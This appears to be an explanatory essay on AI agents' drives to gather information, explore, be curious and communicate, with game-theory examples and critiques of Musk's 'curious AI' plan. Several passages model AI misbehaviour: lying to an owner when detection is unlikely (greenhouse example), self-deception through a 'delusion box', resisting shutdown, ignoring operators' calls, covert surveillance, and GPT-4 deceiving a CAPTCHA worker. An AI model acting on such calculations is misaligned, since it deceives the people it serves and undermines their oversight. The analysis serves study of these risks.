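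Ignorance can also protect an agent from threats, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out. If a robber knows that a bank clerk doesn't know the combination of the safe, he has little to gain by threatening the clerk. Bostrom notes that the standard calculation of the value of information assumes that other agents can't see into the agent's mind. That assumption is false for an AI whose operators can read its memory.

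### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Other exceptions come from agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory on which this can be rational. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argued that it is sometimes irrational to look for more evidence before deciding, because the possible gains do not make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead.

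The walker's choice illustrates this if we raise the value of a sunny walk from 14 to 15. Suppose she values a gamble by starting from its worst result and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. If she hears that it isn't raining, going out guarantees 6 and gives an even chance of 9 more. She values that at 6 + 9/4 = 8.25, more than the 8 she gets for staying in, so she goes out.

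Before she asks, she can evaluate the plan of asking and then going out unless it is raining. The plan guarantees her at least 6, with a two-thirds chance of at least 8 and a one-third chance of 15. She values it at 6 + (4/9 × 2) + (1/9 × 7), or about 7.7. That is less than 8, so she prefers not to know. She foresees that hearing the answer may lead her to take a gamble that she doesn't now think worth taking. If she could bind herself to stay indoors whatever she heard, asking would do no harm.

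Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable for managing one's beliefs as well as for making practical choices.

In 2008 the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld described a related problem for agents whose probabilities are ranges rather than single numbers. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin and a second coin of completely unknown bias, and the agent hasn't seen either result. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the fair coin landed heads and loses 2 if it landed tails, which has an expected value of 0.5.

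Before the agent bets on the fair coin, somebody offers to reveal whether the two coins match. If they do, the fair coin landed heads exactly when the unknown coin did, so the chance that it landed heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the chance is just as uncertain. An agent that judges every bet by the worst probability in the range will therefore refuse this bet whichever answer it hears, so it would pay up to 0.5 to avoid hearing the answer.

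Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that training would weed out such agents because departures from expected utility can lead to guaranteed losses. If he is right, some capable agents may turn down free information, though mostly in situations as specific as these.

### Learning by acting

Good's experiment leaves the world unchanged, but often the only way to find out what an action does is to take it. Taking an action partly for what it will reveal is called exploration. Exploration is essential to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, but it is risky because some errors are permanent.

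Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot tell in advance which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that somebody will periodically return it to its starting point.

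*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption. It considers agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment a computer could in principle simulate, their expected future reward approaches the best achievable from their current position. This standard sounds undemanding, because an agent that falls into a pit counts as optimal once it is doing as well as anyone could at the bottom.

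Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that meets the standard will still end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", by which they mean that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring about its own destruction. Their one assumption about the environment, which they call "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads towards the maximum possible reward for ever. Under that assumption, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent.

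They first prove that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a robot has pressed a red button ten times without benefit and never presses it again. In one possible environment that fits the robot's experience so far, an eleventh press would bring maximum reward for ever. The robot has no evidence that it isn't in that environment, and if it is, it will always fall short of the best achievable reward. To keep its guarantee, it must press the button an eleventh time, and then a twelfth for the same reason. This applies to any series of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

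If each attempt at one of those series has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, the robot has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. With endless attempts the chance falls to zero, so the robot can escape destruction only if the opportunities stop.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

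The theorem doesn't indicate how long destruction will take. The term "incapacitated" is also broad. Cohen and colleagues concede that it doesn't suit a chess program that has no means of destroying itself, but they argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ability to be equally incapable of self-destruction.

A more important limit is that an agent that seeks information only as a means need not meet this standard. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that the moment will never come. The agent discounts reward by 10 per cent for each step of delay. Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and giving up if it fails, is worth 0.5875 to the agent, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the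 agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is less than 1 in 100. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It may be missing something, but it avoids the endless trials that would destroy it. Whether intrinsic curiosity would have a similar stopping point depends on how the agent's designers reward it.

An agent can also learn about dangerous actions by asking someone who knows. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Eventually it performs at least as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues proved a similar result for an agent that begins with no knowledge and never meets the same situation twice. The average gap between its performance and the mentor's shrinks to zero if what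 it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

A low average risk is not enough to keep an agent safe over a long period. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe at each decision has almost no chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore aims to limit the total chance of catastrophe, and presents a method that brings it towards zero.

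An agent without a mentor can choose to do nothing, but this is less useful than having a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that always gets a reward of zero for abstaining, while acting can bring a reward of up to 1 or a loss of any size. If every situation is very unlike anything the agent has seen, it has no safe way to learn when acting would bring a reward.

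People who know the dangers are therefore valuable as teachers to an agent that has a lot to lose, but the agent needs them less as it learns. Both Mentee and the agent Plaut and colleagues describe ask for help less and less often, until they hardly ask at all. By then, an agent that treated people well only because it needed teachers would have lost its reason to do so.

### What the drive means for other people

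People know things, keep records and react to events, so they are a good source of information about any plan that involves them. An agent can ask them, watch them or experiment on them. Good's theorem gives the agent no reason to prefer one method over another except for what it reveals and the resources it takes.

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a town will accept a new bus timetable. As with the crate, the odds are 60 to 40 and a correct guess is worth 1. A voluntary survey gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and takes 0.02 off the payoff, for a net gain of 0.08. Reading the residents' private messages gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and takes off 0.05, for a net gain of 0.25. Imposing the timetable for a month without warning always gives the right answer but takes off 0.20, for a net gain of 0.20. The agent therefore reads the messages. The residents'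 privacy affects this choice only if the agent cares about it or somebody penalises the agent for violating it.

If the law adds an expected penalty of 0.20 to both reading the messages and running the unannounced trial, their gains fall to 0.05 and zero, and the agent runs the survey instead. If it later finds a way to halve the chance of getting caught, reading the messages is worth 0.15, and it goes back to spying. The agent wants the same information throughout, but the expected penalty changes which way of getting it is most worthwhile.

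Such an agent also has reason to gather records about people that look harmless one at a time. One person's shopping list is as useless as a single reading from the 55 per cent scanner, but a million lists may change a decision. Like the farmer with the private forecast, the agent often gains most when people don't know what it has learned about them, because people who knew would change their behaviour or refuse the deal.

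## Whether an AI built to be curious would spare people

An agent that learns only to serve other goals has no reason to pursue a question once the answer can no longer change its decisions. Engineers can instead give a program intrinsic curiosity by rewarding learning for its own sake. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that an AI with enough curiosity would keep humanity alive because people are interesting. His argument depends on what the AI is rewarded for, and researchers have tried several such rewards on much simpler programs.

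### Rewarding prediction errors

Learning by trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. A program that must cross forty rooms to reach a treasure gets nothing in the first thirty-nine, so it can't tell whether it is getting closer. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave the program a bonus whenever it failed to predict the result of its own action:

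r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is what the program observes after acting, φ(s′) is a summary of that observation as a list of numbers, φ̂(s′) is the summary the program predicted, and η scales the bonus. Suppose the program predicts (3, 1) and the actual summary is (0, 5). The squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, so with η at 0.2 the bonus is 2.5. Once the program has learned to predict (0, 4), the bonus falls to 0.1, and the program does better to explore somewhere else.

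A second network compares the summaries before and after each step and tries to work out which action the program took. This training removes details that the program can't affect, such as passing clouds, but keeps noise that the program itself causes. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The next picture was unpredictable, so the bonus for watching never ran out. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

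The noisy TV problem was around before it had that name. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors in 1991, and soon afterwards proposed rewarding reductions in those errors instead. A screen of random noise never becomes easier to predict, so an AI gets no reward for watching it under the second rule.

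Both ideas are still in use. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) rewards prediction errors and outperformed the 2017 method on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. Other current methods reward uncertainty or novel situations. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement in the program's predictions. It describes reliable exploration near a noisy television as an open problem, partly because some existing remedies work so slowly that noise dominates early exploration.

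### Surprise and information

The agent in Orseau (2011), *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, is rewarded only for exploring its world as well as possible. It is a mathematical ideal that assigns a probability to every world a computer program could generate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two versions. An entropy-seeking agent is rewarded for observations it considered unlikely, and an information-seeking agent for observations that change its beliefs about which world it is in.

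The surprise of an observation with probability p is −log₂ p bits. The difference comes from splitting an agent's expected surprise into two parts: the information it expects to gain about the world, and the noise that would remain even if it knew everything about how the world works. In the first two rows below, the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely.

| What the agent can try | Expected surprise | Information gained | Noise |
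|---|---|---|---|
| A switch that always lights the red lamp or always the green one | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One toss of a coin that is either fair or double-headed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.5 bits |
| A screen known to show one of 256 pictures at random | 8 bits | 0 | 8 bits |

An entropy-seeking agent will watch the screen forever, while an information-seeking agent will try the switch and the coin. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, tested this by placing a source of random noise beside their starting point. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, but the information-seeking agent ignored it. In a world without randomness, the last column of the table is always zero, so the two kinds of agent behave alike.

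An agent can also learn only so much from any one question. An agent with one bit of uncertainty about the switch can gain at most one bit of information by pressing it, however often it does so. An information-seeking agent therefore eventually stops investigating each question and moves on to something else.

### Agents that could fake their own inputs

An agent may also find a way to collect its reward without doing the work. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argued that three of the four kinds of agent they considered would use it.

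A reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to set its reward to the maximum. It need not be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing, which is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5. An agent with a fixed goal would feed itself the observations that indicate success. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly would replace them with something easy to predict, and so would no longer observe the world.

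The knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box constantly, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from a message it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau presented arguments for these claims, not proofs. Their agent also seeks entropy, and noise can trap agents of that kind. It avoids the trap in their model because every possible world is a deterministic program. In a noisy world, an information-seeking agent should be able to resist both the screen and the box.

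Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but other kinds of agent can also avoid the delusion box. Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent's utility function should score its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one has more basic problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

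An agent that resists self-deception may still be dangerous to others. Ring and Orseau found that a knowledge-seeking agent whose code can be altered by its environment will also try to survive, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. Operators who plan to switch it off threaten its future discoveries, and the agent may be safer studying them from a distance.

### Musk's argument

Musk announced his plan for a "truth-seeking" AI in a Fox News interview in April 2023. He said an AI devoted to understanding the universe would probably not wipe people out "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Silicon Republic, *Elon Musk is working on a 'truth-seeking' rival to ChatGPT*, 2023). In July, after founding xAI, he said a maximally curious AI would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality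 directly, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

Musk gave a fuller version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that to understand the universe, an AI must be curious and must exist, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. He said it will also want to see what becomes of humanity, because that is more interesting than a planet of rocks. He added that he was talking about probabilities and that an AI might not adhere to its mission.

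Musk gave his latest account in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to an edited Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he still regards curiosity and the pursuit of truth as the most important principles for making AI safe. He said a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. But he doubted that people could give orders to a system a million times more intelligent than they are. He expected it to treat them roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and leaving them alone.

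An AI's curiosity would protect people only if developers could produce the right kind of curiosity. Keeping people alive would also have to be worth more to the AI than any other use of the same resources, and its research would have to be possible without harming or confining them.

### Producing the right kind of curiosity

Scott Alexander, who writes about AI and psychiatry, replied to the July announcement within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe but doubts that anyone knows how to train one. A trainer can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce such behaviour.

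In his example, an AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, so it passes every test. Its actual goal is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, because it would then know everything about the empty space that remained. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people from having children because children would complicate matters.

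The first example also shows that "curious" and "truth-seeking" can describe opposite goals, although Musk uses the words almost interchangeably. An agent that wants to learn needs things it doesn't yet know, while one that wants its beliefs to be true does well in a world where there is little to be wrong about, much like the agent that uses the delusion box to make its inputs predictable.

Alexander also suspected that something dull to us, such as random noise, would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than people do. An information-seeking agent would not be drawn to random noise, but there may be other loopholes. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a version of curiosity that would lead an agent to ignore a screen flickering among a few pictures, but could keep it watching forever if the pictures were always new.

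Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI gave the instruction as text placed ahead of the user's message rather than through training, so the episode is weak evidence about training an AI to be curious. But it shows how far a system can depart from a brief description of what its makers want.

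Musk's remedy is better tools for tracing an AI's mistakes or deceptions to their source in its training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was not reassured. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), he wrote that xAI's former safety team had left and that Musk responded by dismissing safety teams as powerless.

The right kind of curiosity also won't necessarily appear by itself. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can estimate which information will be useful and pursue it without taking any pleasure in discovery. It could even set aside time to investigate oddities with no obvious use, because doing so has paid off before. If they are right, general intelligence will lead an AI to investigate, but a love of knowledge for its own sake must come from something other than general intelligence.

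### More interesting than what?

Musk usually compares people with rocks, but a powerful AI could use the matter and energy that people use for many other things, some of which might interest it more than people do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, asked Musk why an AI would not prefer whatever it could turn people into. Alexander asks the same about intelligent lizard-people, who might start to look attractive to an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years. Yudkowsky and Soares think that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds an AI could build and study would not be human.

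Musk's answer to Patel is the best defence of his position. He said that eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots or solar cells, while the AI would lose the information about humanity and never see how people might develop. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Another million identical robots would teach it very little. The loss of information about humanity would also be permanent, and the AI can't know in advance which questions about people it will later want to ask.

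This seems a good reason for an AI that already controls the solar system to preserve something of humanity. It is weaker for an AI still confined to Earth, where data centres and power stations compete with farms for land and water. It is also a reason to spare people only if the AI needs them alive to keep the information.

Alexander thinks a curious superintelligence would find more efficient ways to study people than keeping them all alive. It could dissect a few thousand to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps as crude as those of the residents in a city-building game. Yudkowsky and Soares mention preserving brains or keeping a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. But a simulation may be wrong in ways that only real people would reveal, and a record of the dead doesn't show what they would have done next. An AI that understood these limits might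 keep some people alive to check its models.

A curious AI would not need to spare everyone, though. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the share who hold some opinion to within about one percentage point, whether the population is one million or eight billion. Studying how whole societies develop would take more people, but the AI might learn more from a few isolated countries than from one connected world, because it could compare them.

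### Studying people without sparing them

Even an AI that found people more interesting than anything else might treat them terribly. Alexander compares this to scientists' curiosity about fruit flies, which seldom benefits the flies. The AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

Consider an AI that wants to know whether long isolation damages memory and gives each answer a probability of one half. It could study people who already live alone, but they differ from other people in many ways, so suppose this gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Or it could lock up people chosen at random and compare them with others left free, which gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. If a method is right with probability p, the information it yields is

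1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Observing people yields about 0.12 bits of information, while imprisoning them yields about 0.71 bits. An agent that wants only information will therefore imprison people unless doing so makes it lose more knowledge elsewhere than it gains.

The same agent does have some reason to leave people free. Prisoners behave differently from free people, and an AI that controlled everyone would learn little about how societies run themselves. Musk's nature reserve would suit a researcher with that interest. But the AI's interest may not last. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen and, once they knew, went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. As with the switch and the lamps, there is only so much to learn from any one question, so a contented society would have to keep raising new ones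 to hold the AI's interest.

The comparison with chimpanzees is not very comforting either. People have set aside reserves for them, as Musk says, but for decades laboratories also infected chimpanzees with hepatitis because their bodies are so much like ours. Concern for their welfare eventually helped the laboratory chimpanzees, but an AI that wants only knowledge would have no such concern.

A truth-seeking AI might not even be honest with the people it studied. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi scientists made discoveries while serving brutal governments, and that an AI could get its physics right while lying to its operators. Musk replied that nobody can fool physics, which is true but doesn't rule out an AI fooling its operators.

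Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey the second order. Musk answers that nobody will be able to give orders to a superintelligence, so how it treats people will depend on its values. That is a reason to choose its values carefully, but it doesn't favor curiosity over other values. Musk also told Patel that he would remind Grok "to expand human consciousness", an instruction it would have little need for if curiosity were enough.

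## The desire to communicate: when it pays to inform, stay silent or mislead

An AI that wants to know the truth has no general reason to share it. Whether it speaks, and whether it speaks truthfully, depends on how other agents will respond, so a desire to communicate is harder to derive from arbitrary goals than a desire to learn. Good's theorem is about an agent's own choices, while a message works only by affecting the choices of others.

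### What messages are good for

Communication serves a wide range of final goals. Suppose an agent wants only to calculate the digits of pi, and rents a computer in a small town. It can ask an engineer why the cooling pump keeps failing. It can arrange with the computer's other users to run its longest jobs at night, so they don't slow each other down. It can offer the bakery next door its waste heat in return for help with the electricity bill, and sign a contract with a penalty clause so the baker doesn't have to trust it. It can also talk the town council out of closing the power station. Agents that want to cure malaria or count grains of sand could benefit from the same conversations.

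Communication is useful in fewer situations than energy or survival. An agent on an asteroid with a solar panel and nobody in reach still needs to get energy and survive, but it has no use for messages except notes to itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning, remarks that reinforcement learning textbooks have no chapter on communication "because with one agent there is nobody to speak to".

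An agent has reason to communicate with its neighbours only if they know something it doesn't or are open to persuasion, and if talking works better than the alternatives. An agent that could predict an engineer's answer would not ask, and one that could run its own power station would not lobby the council for electricity. The drive to communicate should therefore weaken as an agent becomes more powerful than its neighbours, unlike the drive to survive. For now, though, nearly every AI system depends on people who own its hardware and pay for its electricity, so the conditions usually hold.

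### When both sides want the same thing

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest kind of signalling in 1969. Suppose a guard at a mountain pass can see which of two roads a landslide has closed, and a driver below can't. The guard can light a red or a green lantern, but neither colour means anything yet. The guard and the driver are both better off if the driver takes the open road.

The guard has four possible rules: always red, always green, red when the north road is closed, or green when the north road is closed. The driver has four rules for responding. Of the 16 combinations, two always get the driver through, two never do, and the other 12 work half the time if each road is equally likely to be closed. Lewis called the two that always work signalling systems. Once the guard and the driver are using one, neither gains by changing, so the colours keep their meaning even if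 nobody agreed on it.

A useless convention can last just as long. If the guard always lights green, the driver has no reason to look, and if the driver never looks, the guard has no reason to change. With three roads and three lanterns, the two can also settle on a convention that only partly works. The guard might use one colour for two roads and either of the remaining colours for the third. The driver then gets through two-thirds of the time, and neither can improve on that by changing alone.

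Agents can also succeed together without giving their signals the same meaning. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies a sender and a receiver that are in separate environments but always get the same reward, and measures how similarly they interpret the signals.

In a game like this, an agent will tell the truth even to people it doesn't care about. The agent that calculates pi will describe its failing pump to the engineer as accurately as it can, because it wants her to fix the right part.

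### When interests differ a little

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when an informed adviser and a decision-maker want slightly different things. Suppose an AI advises a mayor on what share of the works budget to spend on flood defences. The best share for the mayor is t, which only the AI knows. She considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she spends y, her loss is (y − t)². The AI's servers stand near the river, so it wants her to spend slightly more, t + b, and its loss is (y − t − b)². Both of them know the bias b. The AI's report is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't add to the AI's loss and the mayor can't check it.

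A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows why the AI can't simply report t. If the mayor believed the number, the AI would do better to report t + b. Knowing this, she would subtract b, so the AI would add 2b, and the mayor would soon learn nothing from exact reports.

Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose the AI says only "low" when t is below a cutoff c and "high" when t is above it. The mayor then spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". When t is exactly c, the AI must be indifferent between the two reports, so the amount it wants, c + b, must lie halfway between those two amounts. This gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

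With more reports, the same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length ℓ and there are N ranges, their lengths add up to

Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since ℓ must be greater than zero, N reports are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three reports and 1.2 for four, so the AI can use at most three.

| The AI's report | True value of t | What the mayor spends |
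|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If t is 0.133, the AI wants the mayor to spend 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. If t is any lower, saying "medium" would make the mayor spend too much even for the AI. The higher ranges are wider because the AI is always tempted to exaggerate, and with wider ranges, exaggerating would push spending above what the AI wants.

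Once b reaches 0.25, even two reports are impossible, so the mayor learns nothing. A smaller bias doesn't guarantee that she learns anything either, because there is always another equilibrium in which she ignores whatever the AI says. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the original proof that equilibria with ranges exist, so the theorem still holds.

The mayor's distrust hurts the AI too. Its expected loss is about 0.018 with three reports and 0.086 if she ignores it. If it could bind itself to report t exactly, its loss would be only 0.0025, because she would always spend 0.05 less than it wanted. An agent that places no value on honesty can thus have a strong reason to make itself unable to lie. In models of "Bayesian persuasion", the sender can commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) points out that in many situations nobody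 would have grounds to believe such a commitment. Repeated dealings can partly substitute for a commitment if the agent has a reputation to lose.

### Silence and lies

The mayor in the example is not fooled, because she knows the AI's bias and interprets "high" correctly. Lying benefits the sender when the listener misjudges the sender's aims or trusts the sender too much, which happens fairly often. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes research on "credulity", in which people give a message too much weight even though they know the sender's incentives. If the mayor believed every report, the AI would report t + 0.05 and get its preferred outcome. She would lose about 0.0025, less than the 0.016 she loses with three honest but vague reports. Trusting a slightly biased adviser can therefore be sensible, but the loss grows with the square of the bias.

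The same goal can lead an agent to tell the truth, say nothing or lie. Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse and wants only to grow as many tomatoes as possible. It notices a worn gas pipe. If it tells the owner, she will close the greenhouse for repairs and 200 kilograms of tomatoes will be lost. If it says nothing, there is a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would destroy 10,000 kilograms. The expected loss from silence is 100 kilograms, so the AI says nothing. If the chance of fire were 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 500 kilograms and the AI would report the pipe.

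Now suppose the chance is 1 per cent and the owner asks about the pipe. Silence no longer helps, because if the AI refused to answer, she would inspect the pipe and close the greenhouse. If the AI says the pipe is fine, it still expects to lose 100 to fire. There is also a 10 per cent chance that she catches the lie and replaces the AI with a worse system, which would lose 500, so this risk adds 50 to the expected loss. The total of 150 is less than the AI would lose by telling the truth, so it lies. If she had a 30 per cent chance of catching the lie, the total would be 250 and the AI would tell her the truth. These calculations leave out the safety of the people who work in the greenhouse.

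An early version of GPT-4 lied to a person to get help during a test before its release. It needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts that the model reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, and told the person it had a visual impairment. This one episode doesn't show how often a system will lie. Ngo and colleagues also warn that a system that understands how its developers monitor it could work out which lies their tools can expose, and tell only lies that they can't.

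Not receiving messages can also be useful. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person known to be unreachable has an advantage in bargaining, because no reply can talk him out of his position. For example, two ships are approaching a narrow channel from opposite ends. Going first is worth 3 to either captain, waiting for the other to pass is worth 2, and meeting in the middle is worth nothing. One captain announces that he is entering the channel and switches off his radio. The other can now get 2 by waiting or nothing by entering, so she waits. A threat also has no effect on someone who can't hear it. An agent that generally finds communication useful may therefore still have good reason to ignore its operators' calls when they most want to reach it.

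### Facts that others can check

When the listener can verify what the sender shows, the sender can't lie but can still hide information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both showed in 1981 that hiding information often fails too.

Suppose five people are selling used batteries of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each has a certificate that proves the quality, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If nobody shows a certificate, every battery sells for 3. The sellers of the two best batteries can get a higher price by showing their certificates, so they do. Buyers now expect the remaining batteries to average 2, so the seller with quality 3 shows her certificate as well. The average falls to 1.5, and the seller with quality 2 does the same. Only the seller with quality 1 stays silent, and buyers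 can infer from his silence that his battery is the worst.

This chain of disclosures stops early if showing a certificate costs the seller money. If it costs 0.6, the seller with quality 2 will stay silent, since disclosing would raise her price by only 0.5. The chain also stops early if buyers can't tell whether a seller has anything to show. If half of all sellers, regardless of quality, never had their batteries tested, buyers will pay about 2.57 for a battery without a certificate, and sellers who know that theirs is worth 1 or 2 can hide among the untested. Buyers must also know what the seller wants them to believe. A seller who wants a higher price obviously wants them to think the quality is high, but the aim is less obvious with an agent whose goals nobody chose.

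The second exception probably matters most for AI. An operator who knows that a system has its test results can treat a refusal to share them as bad news. But a system that has read millions of documents stays silent about nearly everything it knows, so the operator can infer almost nothing from its silence about any one fact. The result therefore gives people a reason to ask specific questions and demand answers they can check, but little reason to expect an AI to volunteer what it knows.

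### Whether learning agents come to communicate

An equilibrium is a state that agents have no reason to leave, but they may never reach it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* distinguishes game theorists, who ask whether informative communication can sustain itself, from reinforcement learning researchers, who ask whether agents will discover a useful code at all.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested this by having pairs of programs divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each program had its own hidden values for the items. They took turns making offers, and if the game ended before either accepted, both got nothing. In some versions they could see each other's offers, which were binding. In others they could exchange only strings of symbols with no preset meaning. Some programs earned only the value of their own share.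 Others, called prosocial, each earned the combined value of both shares.

| Pair | No communication | Symbols only | Offers and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The figures give the joint reward as a share of the best possible. Symbols didn't help the self-interested pairs, who mostly repeated the same one. The prosocial pairs used them to share information. A separate program could infer the second negotiator's hidden values from their messages 81 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for self-interested pairs and 20 per cent for a baseline without the messages. The first negotiator conveyed almost nothing useful and had come to act as the listener.

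The results of Cao and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. Self-interested negotiators who value different items still share many interests, and the theory allows some communication when interests differ only a little. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that each game was independent, so a program that misled its partner faced no consequences in later games. Even for the prosocial pairs, talking added only four percentage points.

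The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports similar failures among self-interested agents in other early experiments, where each agent gained by exploiting the group. It discusses rewarding agents for influencing one another as a remedy. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a team of agents first learned to cooperate over a shared channel. The researchers then froze the team's behaviour and trained a self-interested agent on the same channel, and it learned to send messages that manipulated the others. So self-interested agents could learn to communicate, at least when others were already listening. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) even found that teammates developed a language faster when their team competed with a rival.

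Later work has been more encouraging. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a training method that led self-interested agents to signal effectively. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) put a simple learning program in the role of the AI adviser, facing a decision-maker who always understands its current way of reporting. When the two wanted the same thing, any stable outcome gave them at least 98 per cent of the benefit of full information in the paper's main case, even if the program's first messages meant nothing. The outcome usually fell slightly short of the full benefit because the program kept trying out random messages, which made the decision-maker cautious.

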